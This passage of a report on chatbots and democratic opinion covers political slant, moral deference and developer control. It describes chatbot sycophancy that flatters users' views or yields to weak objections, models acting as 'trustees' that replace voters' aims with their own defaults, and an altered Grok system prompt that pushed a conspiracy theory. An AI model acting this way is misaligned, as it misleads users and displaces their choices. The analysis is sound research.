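Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the ordinary AI gave people enough new information to outweigh its flattery. On questions with a right answer, it made them 0.12 standard deviations more accurate. A user who hears five arguments for her view and three against it could still become less sure if she had never thought of those three.

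Few of the 30 decisions were political, and a slight preference about how to share money is easier to change than party loyalty. Conlon and Schwardmann did not find a difference between moral and non-moral tasks, but they did not test whether strong partisans respond similarly. They cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues on four highly polarised political issues, in which ordinary chatbots had no effect on attitudes, though versions instructed to flatter or challenge users sometimes did. Users' familiarity with the issues may have limited the ordinary chatbots' effect, as familiarity perhaps did with Americans' views of Trump.

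Slanted information has more influence on people's views of less familiar policies. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports an experiment on ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters rank candidates in order of preference. Participants used an AI search tool that gave information either for or against the system, in either a neutral or a highly sycophantic tone. The slant strongly affected their attitudes, while the sycophantic tone had a smaller effect. Both effects were weaker among people who had already come across ranked-choice voting.

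People who already trusted AI were less susceptible to the slanted information, while those who believed in the machine heuristic, the idea that machines are more objective than people, were more susceptible. A possible explanation for this apparent conflict is that people who trust AI from experience have also learned when to check it. The comparison is also better evidence about flattering language than about the tilt in Egorov and Sonin's model, because the tone varied separately from which side the information favored.

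### Which pattern the evidence favours

The evidence suggests that chatbots share a political slant when users ask about policy without revealing their own politics. In American studies, that slant is to the left, and users of both parties notice it. It probably matters most on little-known subjects such as voting systems.

Sycophancy affects chatbots' answers more once users reveal their politics, as the conservative Republican test shows. If chatbots remember more about their users, as their developers intend, they may adapt answers to users' politics even when users don't mention their views. Hall argues in *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* that users should openly choose a model's political leaning instead of having it personalised without their knowledge.

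The Japanese audit suggests that chatbots giving voting advice sort voters by their stated opinions, then recommend the same party to many of those on the left. The audit used invented voters, so it cannot show whether real voters would follow the advice.

The evidence that flattery hardens opinions is much weaker than the evidence that chatbots flatter. Across a broad range of decisions, one conversation with a mildly sycophantic AI brought people's views closer together, and on the most polarised issues an ordinary chatbot seems to have little effect in either direction. The greater risk may be that factual beliefs harden, if users who want different policies get different estimates of what those policies would do and take them for neutral information.

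## Does deferring to AI weaken democratic legitimacy?

Surveys of perceived legitimacy show which uses of AI people would accept. They don't measure normative legitimacy, because a decision can lack a justified claim to acceptance even if everyone accepts it. Most of the philosophical arguments about relying on other people's judgement predate chatbots. They are strongest against AI that makes public decisions and against officials who follow AI advice they can't explain. They are weaker against a voter who asks a chatbot for advice and then votes as she likes, though some still apply to her.

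### Taking a moral view on someone else's word

Howell imagines an app called Google Morals that answers ethical questions as readily as Google Maps gives directions. People don't mind depending on Google Maps, yet Howell feels that something is wrong with using Google Morals, even assuming that moral questions have true answers and that some people know them. Doubts about the app's reliability do not fully explain the feeling, because people take directions from strangers without checking their record, and they are usually right to.

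In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) argues that people who defer to others on moral questions miss out on understanding. In one of Hills's cases, Eleanor enjoys meat but realises that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she accepts a reliable friend's word that eating meat is wrong. She may now know that it is wrong, but she cannot say why.

Hills treats moral understanding as the ability to follow an explanation, give one in your own words, and work out what the same reasons imply in a similar case. A voter who takes a chatbot's word that rent control is unfair to newcomers may be correct and still not know what to think when her council proposes to reserve new flats for people who have lived in the town for ten years. Hills also argues that an action has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. On this view, a shopkeeper who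 gives correct change only because someone told him to does the right thing, but his action has no moral worth.

A chatbot can supply reasons as well as verdicts, which may answer part of the objection. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can produce understanding when it is cooperative rather than deferential. Researchers could use Hills's list of abilities to test whether chatbots produce such understanding. A week after a conversation about rent control, they could ask people to explain the case in their own words and apply it to a proposal the chatbot never mentioned. Hearing reasons is not enough, since participants in Landes and colleagues' experiment moved nearly as far towards advice given without them.

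Other philosophers defend deference itself. Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) points out that people often take moral advice and nobody finds it odd. A couple planning a wedding might ask a friend whether it would be fair to request more money from the richer set of parents. Unlike the couple, the friend has no stake in the answer, and may also be better at recognising unfairness, much as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays. A homeowner judging a plan for flats on her own street has the same reasons to distrust her judgement. Enoch's *Moral Deference* goes further, arguing that people have a duty to reduce their risk of doing wrong, which can require them to defer to someone who is more likely to be right.

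The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Hills accepts that some people would do better to follow a good adviser, and describes deference as typically less than ideal rather than always unacceptable. Howell thinks people should often defer if the alternative is a serious risk of acting wrongly.

Sliwa's defence also has a limit in politics. Sliwa argues that troubling cases like Eleanor's involve some other fault, such as ignorance of basic morality or reliance on one person's word about a controversial subject. Deferring to a single adviser on a contested policy question can involve the second fault, because equally thoughtful advisers may disagree about whether a lost job matters five or fifteen times as much as a pay rise. Howell notes that people can check an adviser on moral questions they are sure about and then defer on others. But correctly condemning cruelty does not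 show that a chatbot can weigh jobs against pay.

### When many citizens defer and the outcome binds everyone

Eleanor's decision mainly affects what Eleanor eats, whereas a vote on rent control helps set the rules for every landlord and tenant in the city. This strengthens Enoch's case for deference in one respect. A mistaken policy harms other people just as much when voters have reasoned for themselves, so a citizen should not expect her neighbours to bear that harm for the sake of her own understanding.

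Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, thinks Hills misidentifies the problem with moral deference, since people often trust their own moral intuitions without being able to explain them, and few philosophers object. Fileva argues that the problem lies instead in a person's role in the community. Western societies, at least, expect every adult to help work out what is right, which Fileva calls collective moral governance. They leave physics to physicists because specialists are more likely to find the answer, but no person or group can be relied on to take in every perspective on a moral question, so a community does better when it consults everyone's judgement.

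On this account, even an unexplained objection has some value. If ten tenants feel uneasy about a redevelopment plan, their unease may point to a drawback that the planners missed. If they ask a chatbot instead and repeat its favourable verdict, the council loses that warning. The council may also mistake one opinion for ten, and this risk is greater when voters rely on the same chatbot.

Deference also makes disagreements harder to argue out. A homeowner who loses a vote on new flats can dispute her neighbour's claim about traffic, but she has little to respond to if the neighbour says only that a chatbot recommended the plan. Fileva observes that people discourage each other from defending moral beliefs in this way, except in special circumstances.

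The best reply is that the effect depends on what people would otherwise have done. Someone who finds local politics baffling and stays at home contributes no judgement, so a chatbot that helps her say what worries her about the redevelopment adds a perspective, even if she accepts its estimate of the rents. Fileva also allows deference when the stakes are high and it improves the chance of getting the answer right. She notes that some religious and traditional communities see nothing wrong with it. Lillehammer (2014), in *Moral testimony, moral virtue and the value of autonomy*, likewise argues that whether moral testimony is legitimate depends largely on contingent facts. For AI, those facts include how good the advice is and whether people still bring their own concerns to public debate.

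### Being right and being entitled to rule

Even perfect advice would not settle who should make the decision. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) defines authority as the moral power to create duties by giving commands. A state's commands are legitimate if the process that produced them makes it morally permissible to issue and enforce them. Estlund argues that expertise confers neither authority nor legitimacy, and calls the belief that it does the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know best, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis.

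Estlund proposes that a justification for political power must be acceptable to every qualified point of view. The test disqualifies some views, such as the belief that one race should rule others, but does not require views to be true. Reasonable people disagree about who the political experts are, so no group of experts can justify its rule by pointing to its expertise. Even if the pope knew God's will, Estlund says, atheists could reasonably reject that as a justification for coercing them.

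The economist Bryan Caplan challenged this in a 2006 online debate in Cato Unbound. Estlund concedes in *On Bosses* that a majority also orders people around. Caplan replies in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* that knowing best is a better reason for being in charge than being more numerous. He also suspects that the appeal to general acceptability comes close to assuming that democracy is right.

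Part of Estlund's answer is that elections have authority because they are acceptable to all qualified views and tend to make better decisions than chance, not because of numbers, or even fairness alone. Tossing a coin would treat everyone equally by giving no one any influence, but nobody thinks a coin toss could justify a tax law. Estlund compares elections to jury trials. A verdict binds the jailer even when the jury is mistaken, but it would not if trials had no tendency to reach the truth.

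This argument applies directly to an AI that governs. Such an AI might choose better policies than any parliament and still have no right to impose them, as long as reasonable citizens could doubt its judgement. They currently have grounds for doubt, since Americans in both parties think nearly all the leading models lean left.

The argument does not apply in the same way to a voter who asks a chatbot about rent control and follows its advice. The chatbot has no authority to command anyone, and she can ignore it. Estlund says citizens may form their own opinions about justice using whatever sources they think best, whether or not others accept those sources. So her landlord cannot call the result of the vote illegitimate merely because she and many others took advice from an AI, just as he couldn't if they had taken it from a priest or a newspaper.

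Voluntary deference could still weaken democratic authority indirectly. Estlund argues that elections owe some of their authority to their tendency to produce good decisions. Chatbots would strengthen that tendency if they corrected voters' mistakes about job losses or rents, and weaken it if they steadily misled voters. In the extreme case, an election would be no more likely than a coin toss to produce a good decision. The findings so far are mixed. Participants in Luettgau's study became better informed after using a chatbot, but the models in the Japanese audit recommended a party based on one opinion.

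Deference can also stop being voluntary. If a government printed an AI's recommendation beside each measure on the ballot, voters could still reject it, but the state would be endorsing a source that some citizens reasonably distrust. Estlund's freedom to choose one's own sources does not obviously cover one the state has chosen for everyone.

### Decisions that citizens cannot follow or contest

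Estlund worries about rule by people who know best, and Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* extends that worry to computer systems. Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part in those decisions. The algorithms in question are mundane, such as software that a tax office might use to search its records for likely fraud and choose whom to investigate.

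The case for algocracy rests on the premises that public decisions can have better or worse outcomes and that a procedure is more legitimate if it tends to reach the better ones. If algorithms do this more often than people, giving them more power seems to make government more legitimate. Danaher rejects this conclusion because legitimacy also depends on how a decision is made, including whether the people it affects can understand it and contribute to it. A procedure that gathered accurate evidence by treating witnesses cruelly would fail on these grounds despite its results.

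Danaher distinguishes two complaints about AI systems: that they collect and use people's data covertly, and that their reasoning is too complex for people to follow. Asking for consent would address the covert use of data but leave the systems just as opaque. Putting a person in charge may not solve the opacity either. For example, a tax official who must approve every investigation, but cannot tell why the software chose a particular café, would struggle to overrule that choice, and the café's owner would have no stated reason to dispute.

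People have been found to accept an AI-drafted budget as readily as an ordinary one, provided that politicians pass it. That finding calls for caution because, if the politicians cannot explain the budget, their approval may reassure citizens without giving them an explanation to contest. Danaher is pessimistic about remedies because refusing to use the systems would sacrifice their benefits, and efforts to make them easier to understand, or to make people better at understanding them, may not keep up with the systems.

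*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads rulers to breach duties they owe the public, and that algorithms do not seem to have such duties in the relevant sense. The standards for judging human government may therefore not apply to them. This is a fair objection to blaming the software, but the tax office still has duties. If it owes the café owner a reason for the investigation, it still owes one when its system cannot provide it.

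Danaher's argument applies less strongly to voters who take AI advice. A secret ballot already allows people to vote for bad reasons or none, and everyone can see how the count produced the result. Citizens can also reverse the result at the next election. Officials are different because they exercise power over particular people and usually have to justify how they use it.

Unlike fraud-detection software, an LLM will explain its recommendation in plain English. But the explanation is also generated text, and it may not describe how the model reached its answer. This hardly matters in a debate about rent control, where people can judge an argument on its merits regardless of its source. It matters much more to a tenant whose housing benefit has stopped, because she needs to know the actual grounds for the decision, not just a plausible argument for it.

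### The shortcuts that voters already take

Most citizens have always relied on parties, experts and friends to help them form their political views, so a critic of AI advice has to show that it is worse than the advice it replaces.

*Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, by the political scientist Arthur Lupia (1994), showed how well such reliance can work. In 1988, Californians voted on five complicated, competing measures to reform insurance. Lupia surveyed Los Angeles voters as they left the polls, asking what they knew about the measures and the insurance industry's position on them. People who knew few of the details but knew what the industry wanted voted much like people who knew the details well.

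This shortcut worked because the insurers' interests were obvious. A driver who wanted lower premiums could vote against a measure because the industry supported it, even if she did not trust the insurers. A chatbot's support for the same measure would tell her less, because she could not easily say whose interests it reflected. In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), Lupia and Mathew McCubbins set out more general conditions for learning from what someone else says. The listener must think that the speaker is knowledgeable and either shares her interests or has some outside reason to be honest, such as a penalty for lying or the risk of getting caught.

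In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), the philosopher Thomas Christiano defends a division of labour in which citizens decide what aims society should pursue and how to balance them, while politicians, officials and experts work out the means. Citizens can remain in charge without understanding monetary policy, as long as the experts pursue the aims citizens have chosen.

An AI could fit into this arrangement. In the minimum-wage example, the citizen counted one lost job as equal to 15 pay rises, and 1,000,000 workers stood to get a rise. A chatbot that knew her weighting could tell her that the policy serves her aims if it eliminates fewer than about 67,000 jobs (1,000,000 / 15), and then describe what economists expect. She would defer to the chatbot on the likely job losses but make the value judgement herself. If she asked only whether to support the policy, the chatbot would have to make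 that value judgement as well.

*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and Bakker, 2025) tested how LLMs judge people's interests for them, using four older models from OpenAI and Anthropic and 100 invented American voters. As a "delegate", each model predicted how a voter would vote. As a "trustee", it estimated how each outcome would affect the voter over time and chose the better one.

When the trustees gave most weight to the long term, they usually moved towards expert opinion on subjects where experts agree, such as childhood vaccination. On contested subjects, they moved towards the model's own default answer, which in effect replaced the voters' aims. Averaged across the four models, support for more immigration was 59% among the delegates and 92% among the trustees.

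The models were not always reliable on means, either. The researchers count the benefits of free trade as a point of expert agreement, but both Anthropic models favoured tariffs more when acting as trustees, with support rising from 63% to 99% in one and from 57% to 91% in the other. Real voters could object, unlike the invented ones. Still, the immigration result shows why Christiano's division of labour is hard to maintain when a user asks an AI what would be best for her.

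### How a chatbot differs from a party, an expert or a friend

Chatbots are less accountable than parties, though it is easy to exaggerate the difference. A party that misleads voters can lose seats, while a company whose chatbot misleads them can lose customers or face regulators, but only if somebody notices. Jones and colleagues found that people who never learned the right answers relied on a consistently wrong LLM about as much as on a consistently right one. Experts and friends also often escape the consequences of bad political advice, although friends still have to face the people they advised.

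The interests behind a chatbot's answers are also harder to identify. Voters can tell roughly what a party wants from its name, and many academic journals require researchers to declare their funding. A chatbot's answer may reflect its training, its maker's commercial aims or instructions that the user cannot see. Disclosure can partly fix this. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people a chatbot's persuasive instructions, its influence fell by about half. Disclosure would make a chatbot more like Lupia's insurers, whose advice was useful because voters could allow for the motive behind it.

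A chatbot gives a voter more opportunity to reply than a leaflet does. She can question it for an hour, which few politicians would allow, and ask it for the other side's case. But a sycophantic model may change its answer simply because she objected, even if her objection was weak, and she may mistake the change for a sign that she was right.

A bigger difference is that other people have less chance to reply to what a chatbot says. When a party publishes a false claim about rents, its rivals can rebut it, but if a chatbot makes the same claim in thousands of private conversations, landlords and tenants' groups may never learn of it. Advice between friends is just as private, but friends do not all draw on the same system. Independent audits like the Japanese one can reveal a chatbot's typical answers, but not what it told a particular voter who had spent months describing her life to it.

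AI advice is more worrying than party advice mainly when the motives behind it are hidden and political opponents cannot see the claims they would need to answer. Better disclosure and regular audits would reduce both problems while still letting people ask a chatbot how to vote.

### Comparing AI's influence with a deliberative poll

A rule against all AI influence would forbid a chatbot from correcting a mistake about job losses, so critics need a way to tell good influence from bad. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing AI influence with deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, then give them balanced briefing materials. Participants discuss the issue in small groups, question competing experts and answer the survey again. People who disagree about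 taxes may never agree on which way an AI should move opinion, but they might accept a fair discussion as a guide.

The benchmark uses four American deliberative polls from 2019 to 2023, with 2,460 participants. The polls covered 65 proposals on taxes and benefits, voting, climate and energy, and how chatbots should behave. The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans and measured their views on the same proposals. Three quarters discussed a topic with one of six LLMs, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and the rest talked to an LLM about travel. The models acted as discussion partners and had no instructions to persuade. Conversations lasted about ten minutes.

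After these conversations, average opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had in the deliberative polls. The association was statistically significant for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the proposals about chatbots (p = 0.01). It did not appear among people who had talked about travel. The six models had very similar effects, even though people liked some much more than others.

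The polls had also narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans, by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After AI conversations, the gap changed by +0.03 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. Individual opinions became slightly more spread out after people talked to an AI, though not clearly more than in the travel group (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be responsible, since a flattering chatbot challenges people less than a stranger from the other party does.

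The main result is encouraging but limited. A low p-value shows that an association is unlikely to be due to chance, not that it is strong. The travel group was a third the size of the other, so its averages were less precise and a real association would have been harder to detect. About half the proposals concern chatbots. The researchers left out immigration and several other subjects because the facts had changed since the polls, so the benchmark omits some of the questions on which deference would matter most.

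The same change in average opinion can come from different changes among individuals. Suppose that half of a group rates a proposal at 2 and half at 8. The average rises by one point if discussion moves the opponents up to 4 or if a chatbot moves the supporters up to 10, but the discussion brings the two sides closer and the chatbot moves them apart. However, Hewitt and colleagues found the association within parties and among people with similar initial views, so this cannot fully explain their result.

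A more basic difficulty is that the benchmark is meant to judge a process but compares its outcomes. A chatbot that told users the view poll participants had moved towards would score well, even if those users deferred without thinking. The poll results are public, so models may have learned some of them in training. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, likewise object that a shift on an attitude scale does not show whether someone reconsidered, grew tired of the conversation or deferred.

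The benchmark's creators, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, accept much of this. They say in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. They do not want developers to train models for a high score. They propose treating a score near or below zero as a warning, alongside separate tests of accuracy and fairness. Used this way, the benchmark could help catch harmful influence, but a good score would not show that people had made up their own minds.

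### AI that looks for common ground

An AI can also assist public debate without recommending a policy. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) describes the best-known example, the Habermas Machine. Members of small groups in the UK privately wrote their opinions on a political question. An LLM drafted several statements that might express the group's shared view, and another model predicted how each member would rank them. The system showed members the statement with the broadest predicted support and revised it after they criticised it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

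The system's task was to describe the participants' opinions, which they knew best, so they could check whether its statements were accurate. Users who ask an AI for a verdict usually lack that check. A tenant can tell whether a statement misrepresents her opinion of rent control, even if she can't tell whether a chatbot is right about its effects.

The process still leaves room for undue influence. Somebody has to choose the questions, and participants might accept a polished statement because it sounds like what the group must think. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues warn in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* that LLM summaries can leave out essential points or distort what people meant. One response they describe combines LLMs with a procedure for choosing a set of statements that represents the range of opinion in a group. They also describe a more modest use, in which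 an LLM suggested less hostile wording for people's messages in online arguments about gun control. Participants accepted the suggestions about two thirds of the time, and when they did, the quality of the conversation and respect for opponents improved.

Some later systems have moved away from drafting statements that people can agree on. The display that Fulay, Ravi and colleagues tested in 2026 let people hear about the experiences behind one another's opinions. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues argue that common ground may be the wrong goal on subjects such as abortion, where people can hold coherent but incompatible values. Their prototype, CONSIDER, gives users a serious case for the opposing view to help them clarify their own. If it works as they intend, a user could keep her original opinion and gain the understanding of it that Hills thought Eleanor lacked.

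An agreed statement also has no authority over people who didn't help draft it. A council that used such a system to draft a housing plan would still need to put the plan to a vote.

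## How much influence over public opinion could AI developers gain?

A chatbot's developer, the company that trains its model, largely determines how it answers policy questions. Developers include OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude) and xAI (Grok). Nobody votes on a chatbot's answers about a housing plan, even though a council can put the plan itself to a vote, including one drafted by AI. A developer whose chatbot leaned towards one side would probably move average opinion on an issue by well under a percentage point, which could still decide a close vote. The effect would be larger if many people simply adopted the chatbot's position, or if rival chatbots leaned the same way.

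### How a developer's choices reach users

Developers first choose the text that a model learns from. A model trained on many reports from landlords and few newsletters from tenants would probably produce better arguments against rent control than for it. In the research that Summerfield and colleagues review, models at this stage reflected a wide range of political opinion, roughly in line with their training data.

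In the next stage, feedback training, people or other models rate the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to give more answers like the highly rated ones. Some models leaned more libertarian and progressive after this training, which developers had designed to reduce toxic or illegal output, so the political shift may have been a side effect. Raters also tend to reward answers that echo their own opinions, which encourages sycophancy.

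Developers also write rules for how a model should behave. OpenAI's rules, called the Model Spec, include keeping ChatGPT objective by default while leaving the user in control, but developers must still decide what objectivity requires. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts covering only one perspective where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist" as a sign of bias. A developer applying that rule to rent control must decide whether the economists who oppose it have settled the question or hold one legitimate view among several, and its choice affects what millions of users read.

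A chatbot's hidden instructions, known as the system prompt, can change an answer without retraining. They can specify how a model should respond when the evidence is incomplete or open to interpretation, as it often is on policy. Filters can block some answers. A company that builds its own product on another developer's model can add instructions and filters, so the model's developer is not always responsible for a slanted answer.

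When a chatbot searches the web, its developer also influences which sources it uses. The Japanese audit showed how much this might matter when one party's website is open to AI companies and many newspapers block them. Users seldom see where an answer came from. According to Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026), ChatGPT cited sources for only 6.8% of US prompts in May 2026, up from 1.6% a year earlier. The Reuters Institute found that 9% of people across 27 countries used chatbots for news, but fewer than half of those users (4% of people) said they often or always clicked through to the original source.

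### The 2025 changes to Grok's instructions

For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide", a conspiracy theory about white people in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes it doing so when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics. xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning someone had changed the instructions for the version of Grok that replies to posts on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

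Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI called the change unauthorised and said it had bypassed the usual code review. The company promised more checks on employees who edit the instructions. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, who runs xAI, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In July, after Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, xAI again blamed the instructions rather than the underlying model.

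These incidents show how quickly a few lines of text can alter a chatbot's answers to everyone. Nobody appears to have measured whether the answers changed anyone's opinion. People noticed the May change because the chatbot brought up South African politics in a conversation about baseball. An instruction to mention landlords' costs first whenever someone asked about rent control would have been much harder to spot, and it might have persuaded more people.

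After the May incident, xAI published Grok's system prompts. Outsiders can check them for political instructions, if the published prompts are the ones in use, but the prompts do not show what the model learned in training. The Decoder also reported that Grok had questioned the Holocaust death toll. Outsiders could not find out whether the same change was responsible, and according to The Decoder, xAI had not said.

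### How concentrated the market is

A slanted instruction matters more if the chatbot has many users. *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), by the marketing agency Momentic, uses Similarweb's estimates of visits to seven large chatbot websites in October 2026.

| Chatbot | Share of visits worldwide | Share of visits in the US |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 56.6% | 62.9% |
| Gemini | 24.7% | 16.5% |
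| Claude | 11.7% | 14.8% |
| DeepSeek | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Grok | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| Perplexity | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0.7% | 1.1% |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 93% of these visits worldwide and 94% in the US. But the market has become less concentrated. ChatGPT's worldwide share fell from 79% in May 2025 to a low of 53.7% a year later. Its visits hardly changed, so it lost share mainly because its rivals grew.

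Other measures give very different figures. Fortune (2026) reports app data in which ChatGPT had 45.3% of the market in early 2026 and Grok had 15.2%, whereas the January web figures were 64.5% and 3.5%. TechRadar (2026) reports that ChatGPT accounted for 76.85% of the visits that chatbots sent to other websites in April, when its share of web visits to chatbots was 54.7%.

None of these figures is broken down to show political questions separately. The web figures also leave out Meta AI, which people use inside Meta's apps, several big Chinese chatbots, and the AI summaries in Google's search results. Those summaries appear in at least 43% of US searches, according to Similarweb, so Google's political reach is probably greater than Gemini's share suggests.

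### Illustration: how far one developer could move average opinion

A rough calculation combines a developer's market share with the effects measured in experiments. The numbers below are illustrative and do not estimate any actual company's influence.

shift in average opinion = share of voters who ask AI about the issue × developer's share of those voters × average shift × part of the shift that lasts

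Suppose that 20% of voters ask a chatbot about a ballot measure and half of them use the same developer's chatbot. It moves its users 4 percentage points towards the measure, compared with what they would otherwise have thought, and 40% of the shift remains on election day:

0.2 × 0.5 × 4 pp × 0.4 = 0.16 pp

If the 4 points represent votes, 4 in every 100 users switch from "no" to "yes". In an election with 1,000,000 voters, of whom 100,000 use the chatbot, 4,000 would switch. If 1,600 of them still favour the measure when they vote, the margin changes by 3,200 votes, because each one subtracts a vote from one side and adds it to the other. The measure would then pass because of the chatbot only if it would otherwise have lost by fewer than 3,200 votes, or 0.32% of the total.

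Few votes are that close, but a widely used chatbot gives advice on many votes at once. If the margins on 1,000 local measures were spread evenly between a 20-point defeat and a 20-point victory, a 0.32-point shift would reverse about eight results. In practice the number could be smaller, because a person whose support rises from 20 to 24 out of 100 still votes "no".

Every input is uncertain, and the errors multiply:

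| Input | Low case | Illustration | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of voters who ask AI about the issue | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Developer's share of those voters | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Average shift | 1 pp | 4 pp | 10 pp |
| Part of the shift that lasts | 0.14 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Shift in average opinion | 0.003 pp | 0.16 pp | 1.9 pp |

The high case is about 600 times the low one. For now, the share of voters who ask is probably closer to the low case. Only 8% of Americans were using chatbots for information about the midterms in October 2026, and fewer would have asked about any one measure. Using 0.08 instead of 0.2 for that share reduces the result to 0.064 points.

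The average shift is the hardest input to estimate. A chatbot shifts opinion by roughly ten points when researchers instruct it to persuade, while an ordinary chatbot seems to move people about as much as a web search does. A developer that wanted to influence an election without getting caught would aim for something in between, and experiments have not established how much a subtle slant shifts opinion over months of normal use. The calculation also leaves out people who hear the chatbot's argument from a friend, and people who would have encountered the same argument elsewhere.

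### Illustration: many voters following one AI

Averages don't show another kind of influence, which comes from many people adopting the same verdict. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,001 voters must decide whether a flood barrier would protect their town. The question has a right answer, and each voter independently has a 52% chance of getting it right.

1. On average, 1,001 × 0.52 = 520.5 voters are right.
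2. The standard deviation of that number is √(1,001 × 0.52 × 0.48), or about 15.8.
3. A correct majority needs 501 votes. That is about 1.27 standard deviations below the average, and on a bell curve the number of correct votes reaches it about 90% of the time.

So a crowd of people who each do little better than a coin toss is right about nine times in ten, because their independent mistakes mostly cancel out. This result is called Condorcet's jury theorem.

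Now suppose that 100 of the voters follow one AI that is right 80% of the time, while the other 901 still judge for themselves. On average, 468.5 of those 901 are right, with a standard deviation of about 15.

1. If the AI is right, it contributes 100 correct votes, so only 401 of the other voters need to be right. That is 4.5 standard deviations below their average, and it is almost certain to happen.
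2. If the AI is wrong, 501 of the other 901 must be right. That is 2.1 standard deviations above their average and happens about 1.6% of the time.
3. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.016, or about 80%.

Each follower's accuracy has risen from 52% to 80%, but the group's has fallen from 90% to 80%. When the AI is wrong, all 100 followers are wrong too, and the rest of the town can rarely outvote them. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the sum is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.016, so the majority is right about 95% of the time. The AI improves the group's decision only if it is right more than about 90% of the time, which is how often the group was right without it.

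Using several AIs can help even if none is more accurate. If the 100 followers split evenly between five AIs, each right 80% of the time and independent of the others, the majority is right about 97% of the time. But real models learn from much of the same text and share a political slant, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, and five models that always made the same mistakes would be no better than one.

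Real voters' mistakes are not independent either, because many voters follow the same parties and read the same newspapers. The town would therefore probably be right less than 90% of the time without AI, so a less accurate AI could still be an improvement. That depends largely on whether the AI replaces people's own judgement or a party's advice.

On a question of values, the AI's accuracy no longer settles whether its influence is good. Suppose the town can afford a barrier for only one of two equally large neighbourhoods and has to decide which to protect. There is no agreed right answer, so the 100 followers neither add nor remove error by voting together, but they do decide the vote when it is close. If the other voters split 500 to 401 against the AI's choice, the followers make it win by 501 to 500. It would have lost if one more of the others had opposed it.

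If the 100 had made up their own minds, they might have split evenly, and the neighbourhood with 500 supporters would have won. The developer can therefore influence the outcome of any vote in which the other 901 are fairly evenly divided, but not when they clearly agree. Contested policy questions are more likely than most to divide people closely.

### What limits a developer's influence

Competition limits influence if chatbots lean in different directions. In the first illustration, a rival that also had half the users and moved them 4 points the other way would cancel the effect on average opinion. If both chatbots moved people the same way, the total would double to 0.32 points. American studies find that nearly all the leading models lean left, which makes cancellation less likely, at least for users who do not reveal their politics.

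Users can leave a chatbot whose politics they dislike, and some already want to. DiGiuseppe and Robison mention QuitGPT, a campaign among left-wing organisers, when discussing political donations by AI companies and their executives. If many people chose chatbots for political reasons, the market might come to resemble the one for partisan newspapers. No developer would move average opinion very far, but the opinions of people using different chatbots could end up further apart.

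People can also keep using a chatbot but discount what it tells them. Warning people that ChatGPT was biased against their party cut its persuasive effect by 28%. If the effect fell that much for everyone in the first illustration, the 0.16 points would drop to about 0.12. But people have to suspect a bias before they discount it, and most of DiGiuseppe and Robison's control group had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics. People may also suspect the wrong chatbot, because a politician can accuse an accurate one of bias while a slanted one goes unnoticed.

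Open-weight models are another alternative, and they make it harder for one company to control political advice. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run the model and write its instructions. The original developer cannot then secretly change the instructions for everyone, as someone did with Grok. Any slant from training would remain, though, and the weights alone do not reveal the training data. Open weights also let campaigns train their own persuasive chatbots.

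Independent audits could detect some slants that users miss. An auditor can ask a chatbot the same questions every week and look for sudden changes. This would work better if developers published a dated record of every change to the chatbot's instructions, because an auditor who found a shift on rent control could then check whether the instructions had changed that week. The auditor would still miss a slant that appeared only in conversations with certain users, and a developer that recognised the auditor's questions could make the chatbot answer them differently.

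### The developers' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published tests of their models' political neutrality. OpenAI's uses about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, written from different political perspectives. On immigration, for example, they run from a neutral question about what role the border plays to emotional ones that accuse the other side of racism or describe an invasion. GPT-5 then scores the model's answers between 0 and 1 for five kinds of bias:

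- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

A lower score means less bias. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst scores of 0.138 and 0.107. OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. All the models did well on neutral questions and worse on emotional ones. Strongly worded liberal questions affected the answers more than strongly worded conservative ones.

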